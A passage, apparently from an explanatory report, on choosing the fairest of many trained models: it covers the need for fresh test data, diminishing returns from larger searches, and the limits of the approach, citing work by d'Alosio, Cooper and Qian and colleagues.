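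The developer then needs fresh data to measure the chosen model, since its score on the data used to select it is too optimistic. d'Alosio and colleagues used 50% of their data for training, 20% for choosing between candidates and 30% for the final test. However, one passage in their paper describes the candidates' scores as coming from the test set, which would mean the final test data wasn't fresh. The final test set must also contain enough people from the smallest group, or the developer won't be able to tell whether the search succeeded.

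Larger searches bring diminishing returns. The expected improvement is 1.16 standard deviations with 5 models, 1.77 with 16 and 2.51 with 100. Going from 16 to 100 models therefore takes about six times as much training but increases the improvement by only 42%. The developer also has to repeat the search after every retraining, because the chosen model's advantage does not carry over to new runs of the same training procedure.

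Choosing one model doesn't make its decisions about individuals less arbitrary. Two models with equally small gaps may reject different people, and the search provides no basis for preferring one set of rejections to the other. Cooper responds to multiplicity by using information from many models, as in an ensemble, instead of looking for a single good one.

The search also cannot remove a large gap that every run shares. In Qian and colleagues' experiment with the "attractive" label, even the fairest of the penalty method's 16 models labelled men and women attractive at rates 27.3 percentage points apart.
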